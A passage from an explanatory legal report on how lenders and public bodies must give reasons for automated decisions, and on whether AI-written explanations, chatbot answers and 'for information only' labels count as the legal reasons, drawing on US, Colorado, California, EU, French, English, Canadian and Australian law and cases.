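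The circular gave two examples. If an algorithm refused an applicant because of their profession, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believed that the profession indicated future income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped or what they bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to mention the type of shop, its location or the goods bought.

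According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, including a circular about algorithmic scores in hiring.

The withdrawal of the 2023 circular had limited legal effect, because the circular was by its own terms a general statement of policy that imposed no legal requirements. The requirement to give specific, principal reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B. Only Congress can amend the Act, and the Bureau can change the regulation only through formal rulemaking. The commentary also remains in force, and lenders have a strong incentive to follow it because the Act protects them from liability for acts done in good faith reliance on an official interpretation.

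Much of the 2023 circular only repeated rules that still exist. Under the commentary on the sample forms, for instance, a lender does not comply "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". The commentary also gives an example of specificity: a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

Lenders and applicants lost the Bureau's view of how these rules apply to unusual data. A lender whose model relies on people's professions can now argue more freely that a reason about income is close enough. That argument still looks weak, given the rule about the closest factor. State regulators and applicants who sue can argue against it as the Bureau did in 2023, but they can no longer cite the circular as current federal policy.

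The Bureau has since amended Regulation B itself, in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The rule concerns discrimination: whether the Act covers lending policies that have unequal effects without discriminatory intent, what counts as discouraging people from applying, and credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It did not change the notice requirements, and in late August the commentary on section 1002.9 still set the same requirements for the reasons.

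In the autumn, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, standing in for characteristics that lenders are not allowed to consider, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

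These steps do not add to the contents of a notice, but they affect what a lender might want to write alongside it. An accurate reason is not necessarily lawful. "Length of employment" could be the true reason for a refusal and still be evidence of discrimination if the factor mostly screens out a protected group. A lender that added a paragraph encouraging the applicant to stay in one job longer would draw attention to that factor and present as sensible advice something an examiner might question.

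### Colorado

Two states will add their own duties on 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces a 2024 law on AI discrimination that never took effect. It applies to decisions about lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and public benefits, with special rules for insurers and health-care organisations. Unlike the federal notice laws, it therefore covers employers that use their own CV-scoring software.

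#### When the duty applies

An organisation has duties under the act when it uses automated technology to "materially influence" a decision. This means the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. A score can meet both conditions even if a person makes the decision, so the loan officer's careful review, which weakened the applicant's position under the GDPR, does not by itself remove the lender's duties under the act.

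Even simple technology can qualify under the act. Software that adds up an applicant's points from the example lender's table processes personal data and produces a score, so it appears to qualify. The act excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. A lender whose staff keep the table in a spreadsheet might rely on that exclusion, but it fits poorly where the total alone decides the outcome.

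The act probably does not cover the language model that writes an added explanation. The model runs after the refusal, so it cannot influence the decision, and the act does not count communicating a decision as a consequential decision. The act also excludes technology that gives consumers information in ordinary language if it is not intended for use in consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in them. A lender would lose these protections if its staff consulted the model's text when reconsidering the application.

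#### What the person receives

Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must send a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. It must also explain the person's rights and provide a simple way to request more information about the system, including its name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

The person can then ask how to correct factual mistakes in the data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant in the example could correct a card balance that the supplier had recorded wrongly, but could not demand a change to the 40 points themselves.

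The person can also ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, look at the underlying evidence, and not simply default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the principal factors behind the score. If a supplier calculated the score, the lender may therefore need the breakdown from the supplier, even though it does not have to send it to the applicant. The act requires suppliers to provide what lenders need for their disclosures but protects trade secrets, so a supplier might still try to withhold the breakdown.

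#### What the state's rules add

The act does not explicitly require the organisation to give the reasons for its decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would have required it to state the principal reasons "with specificity". The draft gave "credit score and length of employment" as a sufficiently specific example. If a score was a principal reason, the organisation would have to disclose the person's score and the personal data behind it. If the organisation had inferred something about the person, such as their socioeconomic status, it would have to identify the inference and the data that led to it.

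The state published a revised draft of the rules on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that several provisions still went beyond the act, including a presumption about when technology materially influences a decision.

Colorado has adopted final rules, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The rules count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, so the duties also apply to automated decisions about existing loans. They also set out when a company can decline a request for human review. An organisation preparing its disclosures should check whether the adopted text keeps the August draft's requirements on reasons and scores, because the act does not spell them out.

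Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so individuals cannot sue under it. Until 2030, an organisation usually gets 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed, though the attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The state has also told businesses that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapt. Crenshaw complained that this promise does not bind the state. An organisation that gives applicants a vague or late disclosure may therefore face no consequences for a while.

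#### Lenders that already send federal notices

A lender does not have to send a second notice in Colorado if its notice under ECOA and, where applicable, the FCRA also meets the state's requirements. An ordinary federal notice usually will not meet them, because reasons such as "proportion of card limits in use; payment record" do not mention the role of a scoring system.

The act allows the lender to add a brief statement that automated technology materially influenced the decision, and to tell the person how to get more information and use their rights. A lender could argue that this statement is enough, but the act can also be read to require a proper description of the technology's role in every case. Two or three more sentences would settle the doubt with little effort.

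The exemption covers only notices, so the lender must still offer correction and human review. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, said the least burdensome option was to pair the federal notice with a separate Colorado disclosure. But it warned that lenders could not responsibly put qualified reviewers, training and record-keeping in place within weeks, and it asked for nine to twelve months without enforcement.

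### California

California's new rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act apply more narrowly. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in the *A view from DC* column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, they apply only when a business uses technology to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The careful loan officer's involvement would therefore take the decision outside the rules. The business must also be fairly large (one threshold is annual revenue of about $28 million) or deal heavily in personal data.

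The business must give people much of the information before it makes the decision. By the time it collects the data it plans to use, it must tell them which categories of personal information affect the output, how it uses that output and what role any human has.

After the decision, the business has to give an explanation only if the person asks for one. It must then explain the purpose of the system, how the system processed that person's information to produce the output, what the output was and how the business used it. This goes further than the description of the system's role that Colorado requires and is closer to the European right to know the procedure actually applied. The Privacy Act generally gives a business 45 days to answer, which it can extend once by another 45.

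The business must also let people opt out of the automated decision and go through an alternative process, or let them appeal the result to a human who can overturn it. One of the exceptions covers hiring and admissions software that a business uses only to assess someone's ability to perform, if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

These rules will not apply to most consumer lenders' credit decisions. The Privacy Act exempts personal information that a lender handles under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law that protects people who apply for personal loans. It also exempts much of the use of credit reports that the FCRA regulates. A rejected job applicant in California may therefore be able to learn more about an automated decision than the example applicant can.

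| | Regulation B | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A refusal of credit, by a person or a program | Automated output that materially influences an adverse decision | A significant decision without human involvement |
| **Content** | Specific principal reasons | The decision, the system's role and the person's rights | Advance notice; on request, how the system processed the person's data and the result |
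| **Deadline** | 30 days from a complete application | 30 days from the decision | Notice by the time of data collection; generally 45 days to answer a request |
| **Human review** | None required | On request, where commercially reasonable | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |
| **Lenders under federal law** | Always covered | One notice can serve both laws if it meets both sets of requirements | Exempt for most consumer credit data |

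### The system's role and the reasons for the result

The difference between the federal and Colorado duties is easiest to see on the example applicant. The lender could describe its system's role like this:

> We refused your loan application because an automated system scored it below our minimum. No member of staff reviewed the application.

This is clear, true and useful, but it would fail as a statement of reasons under Regulation B because its only reason is that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score. The short federal notice lists the card balances and the payment record as reasons, but does not indicate whether a person or a program made the decision.

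The second applicant, who lost 80 points on income, would get the same description of the system's role, because the system played the same role in both cases. Only the principal reasons would differ. Knowing the system's role helps an applicant decide how to challenge a refusal. For example, someone who knows that no person looked at the file has a good argument for asking a person to review it. The applicant can then use the principal reasons to identify what to challenge, such as a card balance that the supplier recorded wrongly.

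Even with both texts, neither applicant would know how close they came to passing. Colorado's August draft would have required the lender to reveal the score of 245, but it did not expressly require the lender to reveal the passing score of 295.

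## When an explanation counts as the legal reasons for a decision

Suppose the example lender sends both the short notice and two friendly paragraphs from a language model. Whether the paragraphs belong to the lender's legal reasons depends less on their label than on how the lender and any later reviewer use them. A text is *authoritative* if it does at least one of these jobs:

- The decision rests on it.
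- It meets the decision-maker's legal duty to inform the person or give reasons.
- A court or other reviewer will judge the decision by it.

The basis for a decision and the explanation the law requires are often in different documents. The lender bases the refusal on the points table and the applicant's 245 points, which the applicant may never see. The notice meets the legal duty, but the lender writes it after the refusal, so it cannot be the basis for the refusal.

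A court judges a decision by a text only if the decision's validity depends on the reasons given in that text. The court may also read a lender's emails or chat logs to find out what happened, but then it is using them as evidence.

### The argument for sharing

A lender that wants to send the paragraphs and keep them out of its legal reasons can argue like this:

1. The lender made the decision before the text existed, and the decision does not depend on it.
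2. The official notice meets the legal duty by itself.
3. The text neither contradicts the notice nor adds reasons to it.
4. The person knows which document counts.

Therefore the lender can share the text without making it part of the legal basis.

A decision cannot rest on an AI explanation written after it was made. If the notice meets the legal requirements on its own, the explanation doesn't have to. And if the explanation adds no reasons and the person knows which document counts, a reviewer has little cause to judge the decision by anything except the notice and the record behind it.

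The argument concerns only legal status. A text could meet all four conditions and still mislead, for instance by exaggerating how much a lower card balance would help. This wouldn't contradict the notice, because the notice doesn't mention how much anything would help.

### Whether the decision really came first

Organisations often use software to prepare material that a person reads before deciding. Bellissimo Law Group (2026), a Canadian immigration firm, argues that case summaries and refusal templates shape an officer's reasoning even when the officer signs the final decision. If that is right, the claim that "the decision came first" may hold only for the signature, because the software had already influenced the officer's reasoning.

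In 2026, Canada's immigration department (IRCC) refused an application by Kémy Adé, a biomedical researcher, in a letter that described job duties Adé had never performed or claimed (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). A disclaimer in the letter said that generative AI had supported the processing of the application. It added that an officer had verified all the generated content and that the department had not used AI to make or recommend a decision, according to the Toronto Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. An earlier IRCC briefing note, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, had ruled out any use of generative AI tools to support decisions on applications.

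If the officer read the invented duties and relied on them, the refusal was based on generated text, and the disclaimer was wrong. If the duties came in only when someone drafted the letter, the refusal may have had a better basis, but the department gave Adé false reasons for it. Nobody can tell from the letter which happened.

Canadian courts have so far looked at the officer's role. According to Law360 Canada, they accept software-assisted processing where a human officer remains responsible for the decision. But the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* explains that a tool can make the decision unreasonable if it gives the officer a truncated view of the file.

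The best reply to the objection is that a decision-maker can arrange its process so that the claim is true. In the example, the lender's table produces a refusal as soon as the total comes to 245. If the lender stores the result and the points before it runs the language model, the model's paragraphs cannot have influenced the decision. This is much harder to show when a person decides, because drafts are often in the file while the person is still deciding.

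English courts can treat internal records made before a decision as part of the reasons for it. A 2020 judgment published by The National Archives concerned a social landlord, Inclusion Housing, that challenged a regulator's finding that it did not meet the required standards. The judge allowed the regulator to rely on internal logs and meeting records from before the decision, so far as they were consistent with the published reasons, because they recorded its reasoning at the time. A court could consider a language model's draft on the same basis if an officer had it on file before signing the decision.

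### Whether the notice is enough by itself

A lender whose added text is good will be tempted to put less in the notice. If the notice then falls below the legal minimum, only the added text could meet the duty.

Very short reasons can be legally inadequate. No5's *R (Quilligan) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2025) describes a case in which the British justice secretary refused in a single-line email to revoke a person's recall to custody. The High Court held that the reasons were inadequate. Reasons need not be elaborate, though. Under the standard that the judge applied to Inclusion Housing, which comes from a 2004 planning case, reasons can be brief and cover only the main issues, but they must let the reader understand why the decision was made.

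A public body also can't count on being able to supply missing reasons later. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU's own institutions to give reasons, and Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes this part of good administration. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), the Court of Justice held that an institution must in principle send the reasons with the decision, and that it cannot make up for leaving them out by giving them once the person has sued.

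French public authorities must explain much more when they use an algorithm. *Cadre légal et éthique des algorithmes* (Castets-Renard, 2017) describes a 2017 decree that requires an authority to give an intelligible explanation to anyone who asks about an individual decision based on an algorithm, within the limits of legally protected secrets. The explanation must include the parameters and any weights the authority applied to the person's situation. A 2018 law let authorities fully automate more decisions, provided they keep mastery of the algorithm as it changes. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, defined mastery as the ability to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the authority applied the processing to them.

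In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld these rules and concluded from them that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. So a French benefits office could not use a scoring system it did not understand and leave a language model to write a readable explanation of the score. That text would be the explanation the law requires, and the office would have to know that it was true.

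The objection is therefore strongest where the law requires a full and readable explanation, as the GDPR does on request. A decision-maker can check whether the added text is only an extra by asking whether the notice, together with any answer to an access request, would satisfy the law without it. A US credit notice with specific and accurate reasons usually passes this check, but a notice with only "your application did not meet our criteria" fails, however good the added text is.

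### Whether the text adds a reason

The condition that the text add no reasons looks self-defeating, because there is no point in sending text that only repeats the notice, and anything more seems to add reasons.

English courts distinguish between later evidence that clarifies the reasons for a decision and later evidence that replaces them. In *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, decided in 1995 and reported in 1996, a man who had moved from Greece asked the council for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his account, got no reply, and refused him on the ground that he was intentionally homeless. After he went to court, the council's officer swore that the true reason was that the man had accommodation available in Greece. The Court of Appeal would not let the council change its reasons. Later evidence may correct a slip or clarify unclear wording, but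 Lord Justice Hutchison held that its function should generally be "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction".

Courts sometimes accept an authority's later explanation of its reasons. Solicitors Journal's *Loud and clear* describes a case about licensing a sexual entertainment venue, in which the judge thought it "plainly appropriate" for a council to rely on amplified reasons from its licensing committee. In the Inclusion Housing case, the judge regarded most of the regulator's later witness evidence as elucidation. But courts are more suspicious of explanations written after a claim has begun, since people naturally defend a decision that is being challenged.

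The same distinction applies to the example lender's paragraphs. The notice gives "proportion of card limits in use" as a reason, so "you had drawn most of your card limits" makes that reason clearer. "You were 50 points short of passing" doesn't change the reasons either. "Your income lowered your score too" adds a reason, because income isn't in the notice. Saying whether a factor was too high or too low can clarify a listed reason or contradict it. If the notice lists "number of credit accounts" and the model writes "too many" when the lender's rule penalised too few, the explanation contradicts the real reason.

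A text can be useful without adding reasons to those already in the notice. It can put the existing reasons in plain language and give their size and direction. Most people would give a language model a broader task if they asked it to explain the refusal.

US federal courts apply a related rule to government agencies. In the Supreme Court case *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission found no dishonesty, but it refused to let the managers convert those shares into stock of the new company, although other preferred shareholders could. It based the refusal on what it took to be an established court rule against such purchases.

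No such rule existed. The Commission then defended its order in court on other grounds, including its long experience with reorganisations. That might have been a good reason, but the Commission had not acted on it. The Court held that an order must be judged on the grounds the record shows the agency acted on. Because Congress had given the judgment to the Commission, a court could not supply one that the Commission had never made.

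The case went back to the Commission, which reached the same result for new reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. An agency can therefore replace its reasons, but only by making the decision again, not by writing a better explanation of the old one.

### Whether the person knows which document counts

People do not separate the letters they receive by legal function, so someone who gets a terse notice and a clear two-paragraph explanation from the same lender will probably act on the explanation. The problem is hardest when a text looks like a decision but nobody has made one, as happened in the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

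Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest, which he asked it to cancel. A tax officer keyed some details into a template system, which generated a letter that the officer did not read. In the letter the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich borrowed money from a bank because of the letter and paid on time. In 2016 the office cancelled only a very small part of the interest and sought the rest.

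All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle everything. Two of them still found for the tax office. In their view, a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it, and the officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest. They accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such mix-ups were unlikely to be common.

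Justice Kerr dissented, reasoning that an authority should not be able to disown a letter that looks like its decision, comes from an officer with the power to make it, and gives the recipient no warning that anything is wrong. Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare as more decisions involve software, and pointed out that some Australian statutes already treat a computer program's output as the agency's decision. In a commentary, The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court had refused to hear a further appeal, and said the fine legal distinctions were of little practical help to anyone running a modern tax system.

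The majority's view gives decision-makers little reassurance about automated decisions. On that view, a stray generated sentence does not become a decision just because the reader takes it for one. But the mental-process test fits badly with a refusal that no human considered, and if it applied there, the official refusal would not be a decision either. Kerr's approach suits automation better, and it gives a careful lender reason to warn the reader. If the text points to the notice, and the notice is easy to find and written in plain words, the applicant has been put on guard in a way Pintarich never was. A short label may not achieve that, because readers may not notice it or understand it.

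### What carries over to private firms

Most of this law binds only public bodies. A tax office or a benefits agency uses powers that a legislature gave it, so a court asks whether it used them properly and for reasons it can defend. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that US courts will uphold a statute, or a lower court's judgment, on grounds nobody gave at the time. Courts are stricter with agencies. A private lender generally needs no public-law justification for refusing a loan, as long as it breaks no rule on matters such as discrimination, and no court has to uphold its refusal.

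| Public-law rule | Whom it binds | Nearest equivalent for a private lender |
|---|---|---|
| A court judges an order on the grounds the agency acted on | US federal agencies | A credit notice must state the actual principal reasons |
| Later evidence may clarify the reasons but rarely replace them | Public bodies in England and Wales | No direct equivalent, but conflicting accounts can be evidence against the firm |
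| Reasons must accompany the decision | EU institutions | The GDPR right to an explanation, on request |
| The authority must be able to explain its algorithm in detail | French public authorities | The same GDPR right |
| A decision needs a conclusion and an outward act | Australian officials using statutory powers | Contract law and other rules on promises |

For a private firm, the added text is more likely to be used as evidence than as the reasons by which a court judges the decision, but that can be just as damaging. In US employment discrimination cases, a jury may treat an employer's shifting explanations as a sign that the official reason is a pretext. If an employer's rejection letter gives "lack of experience" as the reason and its language model then writes about "cultural fit", the employer has created such evidence against itself.

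Pintarich's lawyers tried to argue on appeal that the letter was a binding contract, or that the tax office could not go back on it once Pintarich had relied on it. The court refused to hear these arguments because they were raised too late, so it did not decide whether they were right. If a private lender's model generated a promise of approval, the lender would face both arguments from the start, along with any liability for misleading the customer.

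### Five test cases

#### The text is the only explanation

If the lender sends only the two paragraphs, it cannot claim that the notice is enough, because there is no notice. Anyone reviewing the refusal has only those paragraphs to go by, just as the High Court in Quilligan's case had only the single-line email. Labelling the paragraphs "for information only" does not supply the missing notice. In the US, they might even satisfy part of Regulation B if they happen to state the specific principal reasons accurately and arrive within 30 days, although the lender told the applicant not to treat them as its reasons.

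#### The text names a reason that the notice omits

The notice lists card use and payment record. The paragraphs also mention income, which is accurate because the example applicant lost 20 points on it. If income was important enough to be a principal reason, the notice is incomplete and the paragraphs help to prove it. If income was a minor factor, the notice may be fine, but the applicant has two different lists from the same lender and can't tell which one matters.

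A court will usually not let a public body defend a bad decision with a reason it gives only later, but the affected person can use that later reason to argue that the stated reasons were not the real ones. An extra reason in the explanation therefore carries a legal risk for the public body and hardly any legal benefit. The public body should compare the reasons in the explanation with those in the notice before sending either, and correct the notice if it omits a real reason.

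#### Appeal staff rely on the text

The applicant asks the lender to reconsider. A staff member reads the model's paragraphs because they are easier to follow than the points, and confirms the refusal. The new decision therefore depends on text that played no part in the original one.

A review of this kind can be a decision in its own right. In the Inclusion Housing case, the regulator delayed publication while it seriously reconsidered its finding, and the judge treated the outcome as a separate decision that the landlord could challenge. A flat refusal to reconsider would not have counted as a separate decision. According to a commentary on Casemine, a legal database, the Irish High Court has held that fairness required the state to give notice when it relied on new matters at the review stage. Relying on the model's paragraphs at review raises the same fairness problem if they contain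 something the first decision-maker never considered.

Reviewers should still be able to read the paragraphs, because the applicant may be complaining about them. A reviewer can use them to learn what the lender told the applicant, then check the points, the data and the cutoff to decide whether the refusal was right.

#### One model recommends the refusal and writes the text

In a recent American case, Judge McMahon (2026) ruled on the National Endowment for the Humanities' termination of more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*). Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency had given ChatGPT brief descriptions of the grants and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and for a short explanation. One project labeled DEI was an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the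 Soviet Union, according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump’s DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*.

The government called ChatGPT an "intermediary step" and argued that any bias in the classification came from the tool. SDNY Blog's *“The Devil Made Me Do It” Defense Rejected* reports that Judge McMahon rejected this argument because the staff had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. The judge found no evidence of meaningful review of whether the rationales made sense, the Miami Herald reported. The ruling was about free speech and statutory authority, so it sets no rule for private lenders' notices. But the facts closely fit the definition of authority, because staff asked for a classification and a rationale together and acted on them, which made the rationale part of the basis for the decisions.

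Suppose a lender's model returns only the word "refuse" and writes its explanation a day later, when somebody asks. The explanation correctly comes after the decision, so the refusal did not rest on it. But the lender has no points table or human reasoning, so it has nothing independent of the explanation on which to base the official notice. If it copies the model's explanation into the notice, that explanation becomes the stated reasons. Using a different model to write the text would not help unless the lender had some other record of why the first model refused.

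#### The text comes weeks later in a chat

Five weeks after a refusal, an applicant asks the lender's chatbot why it turned them down. If the lender sent a full notice at the time, the chatbot's answer is normally just an added explanation. The English judge in the Inclusion Housing case took the same view of later correspondence, saying that the lawfulness of a decision depends on the position when the authority made it.

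A chatbot's reply can still become the lender's official answer. If the lender's notice only mentioned the right to request reasons, Regulation B gives the applicant 60 days to ask. If the applicant asks the chatbot within that time, the lender must give specific reasons within 30 days. Under the GDPR, a person can request access without using a particular form or mentioning the law, so the same question might also count as a request for the procedure and principles behind the refusal. If the chatbot treats the question as casual conversation, the lender could be in breach.

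The applicant may also have paid off their cards by then, for example. A chatbot with access to their current balances could explain the old refusal with the wrong data, or tell them that they now qualify. The lender should make the chatbot answer from the record stored on the day of the refusal, and send any question about a new loan to the people or system that can approve one.

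## What the label "for information only" changes

A lender worried about its chatbot or its friendly two-paragraph explanation will probably add a line such as "for information only, not the legal basis of our decision". The line could change how a court or regulator treats the text and how much the applicant relies on it. Neither effect guarantees the other, since a court might respect a label that the applicant never noticed, and the label may give the lender no defence even if every applicant reads it.

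### When a company answers for its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known case about a chatbot's wrong answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but the airline would not pay.

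The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it was careless in making it, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

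Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was linked, much as a lender might point out that its official notice was correct. The tribunal answered that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another, and that Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate. A clear label could give an applicant such a reason, so the decision leaves some room for labels to work, but the tribunal did not have to rule on one. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

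The decision has limited weight elsewhere because, as Business Law Today notes, it did not come from a court. A refused applicant would also have a harder case than Moffatt. The tribunal based the duty of care on the relationship between a service provider and its customer, and a lender could argue that the applicant never became a customer. The loss is harder to prove too. Suppose the lender sends the example applicant the false sentence about income, and the applicant pays a broker to arrange a smaller loan, which the lender also refuses. The applicant might recover the broker's fee, but not the value of the original loan, because the explanation did not cause the original refusal.

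### Deceptive practices in the United States

A regulator can act without proving that anyone lost money. The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 prohibits lenders and other financial firms from engaging in deceptive acts or practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they do. The firm need not have intended to mislead anyone.

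The sentence "Your application would have been approved if your income had been higher relative to the loan" seems to meet this test. The applicant would reasonably take it as a statement of fact from the firm that knows the rule, and might well change their plans because of it. A regulator would probably not be interested in one such sentence in one letter, but might be if a prompt produced it for thousands of people.

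In 2017 the CFPB applied the prohibition to labelled information about credit. It took action against TransUnion and Equifax, two of the three largest US credit reporting agencies, for selling consumers scores that lenders typically did not use. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2017) against TransUnion, the company's advertisements implied that lenders or landlords would check these scores. Some of the advertisements led to the disclaimer "The score you get from us may not be the one your lender uses".

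The Bureau found two faults with that disclaimer. It was usually in fine print at the bottom of the page, far from the claims it was supposed to qualify, or on a later page. The words "may not" were also too weak, because a lender was "highly unlikely" to use the TransUnion score. The order required TransUnion to tell consumers that the score was not likely to be the one lenders used.

Experian, the third large agency, used wording even closer to "for information only": it described its PLUS Score as "for educational purposes" and said that lenders did not use it. But its advertisements also invited people to check their score "to know what to expect" from lenders. A separate CFPB *Consent Order* (2017) found this marketing deceptive even though the disclosure was accurate, because the disclosure was not always conspicuous and often appeared far from these claims.

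Both orders define a clear disclosure in detail. It must be difficult to miss and easy for ordinary people to understand. On a website or in an app, it must be visible to consumers without clicking a link or hovering over an icon. Nothing else in the communication may contradict it. An added text headed "Why we refused your loan" would fail the last requirement if the lender disclosed in a footnote that these were not the reasons, however large the footnote was.

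These were settlements in which the companies neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court tested the Bureau's reasoning. The payments also related to conduct other than misleading scores. The CFPB announced more than $17.6 million in refunds and $5.5 million in penalties from TransUnion and Equifax, which had also enrolled people in paid subscriptions without making that clear. TransUnion's refunds do not measure the harm from misleading scores, because the order defines the affected consumers as about 700,000 people who had cancelled such subscriptions. Experian paid a $3 million penalty, partly for showing people advertisements before their free credit reports.

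All three companies were selling something, but a lender's explanation is usually free, so a lender could argue that its text is customer service rather than marketing. That argument is weaker if the text recommends the lender's own credit-building card.

Federal enforcement is also much weaker than it was in 2017. The CFPB later sued TransUnion for allegedly breaking the agency's order, but dropped the case for good in February 2025. In November 2025, American Banker's *CFPB makes early exit from consent order against TransUnion* reported that the CFPB was filing no enforcement actions. But the prohibition still stands, and state attorneys general can enforce it against many lenders.

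### Unfair practices and personal data in the EU

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a similar test. A trader's statement is misleading if it contains false information or its overall presentation deceives the average consumer, and if it is also likely to lead the consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. These decisions include whether to buy something and on what terms. Advice to apply again for a smaller loan clearly bears on such a decision. It is less clear whether the directive covers a text that only discourages a refused applicant from asking for a review, because the applicant has no contract with the lender to enforce.

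In a 2015 case, the Hungarian cable company UPC gave the wrong dates to a customer who had asked which period a bill covered. The CJEU held that this could be a misleading commercial practice even though it affected only one person and the customer could have found the correct dates elsewhere. A lender therefore could not excuse a false explanation by relying on the official notice alone.

The directive protects consumers, so it does not help rejected job applicants or people refused a state benefit, but the GDPR covers them too. Under Article 5, organisations must process personal data fairly and keep it accurate, and under Article 16 a person can have inaccurate data corrected. If a language model writes that the example applicant "missed several payments last year" and the lender stores the letter, that statement must be accurate. The GDPR has no exception for statements marked as informal.

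The accuracy principle may also cover a statement about how the scoring rule treated someone, but this is less certain. The CJEU held in 2014 that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not personal data, but in 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were. "Your income was the main reason" looks more like the examiner's comment, since it concerns one person and evaluates their circumstances. The fairness principle also matters, because the European data protection authorities interpret it to exclude processing that misleads people. A prominent label could help an organisation show that it was open about the text's limits, but it could not make a false statement accurate. Correcting the statement would not reverse the refusal.

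### Automated guidance from US agencies

Government agencies have longer experience with helpful text they do not vouch for. In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) examined the chatbots and other tools that US federal agencies use to explain the law to the public. They studied the tools' answers and interviewed officials, but not users. One tool, the immigration service's virtual assistant Emma, had by then answered more than 35 million enquiries.

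The agencies have a good case for offering these tools. A federal statute requires agencies to write clearly, and officials told Blank and Osofsky that many people will not read complicated legal rules. Staff are also scarce, and in early 2022 a taxpayer who phoned the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had about a one in nine chance of getting through. For many users, the realistic alternative to the tools is no answer. Officials also said the tools help accountants and lawyers and let an agency state its view of the law openly. A lender can make a similar case, since the applicant in the example would otherwise get a notice with two phrases in it.

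The answers are simpler than the law. Blank and Osofsky found tools that presented unsettled law as clear, added the agency's own interpretation, or left out exceptions. They call this "simplexity", which their book chapter *Simplexity* (2025) defines as occurring when a government explains the law simply without either pointing out its complexity or simplifying the law itself. As a result, an answer that is right for most people can be wrong for the person who asked.

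That person usually bears the cost. Taxpayers cannot use an automated answer to protect themselves from penalties, according to the UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025). Yet most people have no lawyer to check the answer, so Blank and Osofsky describe such guidance as practically binding on the public, even though the agency can disown it.

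Blank and Osofsky recommend clear disclaimers but do not think they are enough. When a tool's statement of a rule does not depend on the user's answers to questions, they would let people who reasonably rely on it hold the agency to it. They would also protect people who reasonably rely on any of the tools from penalties. The Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that commissioned their study, adopted 20 of their recommendations but not the proposal to bind agencies. Some agencies have since improved their disclaimers and their records of what they told people.

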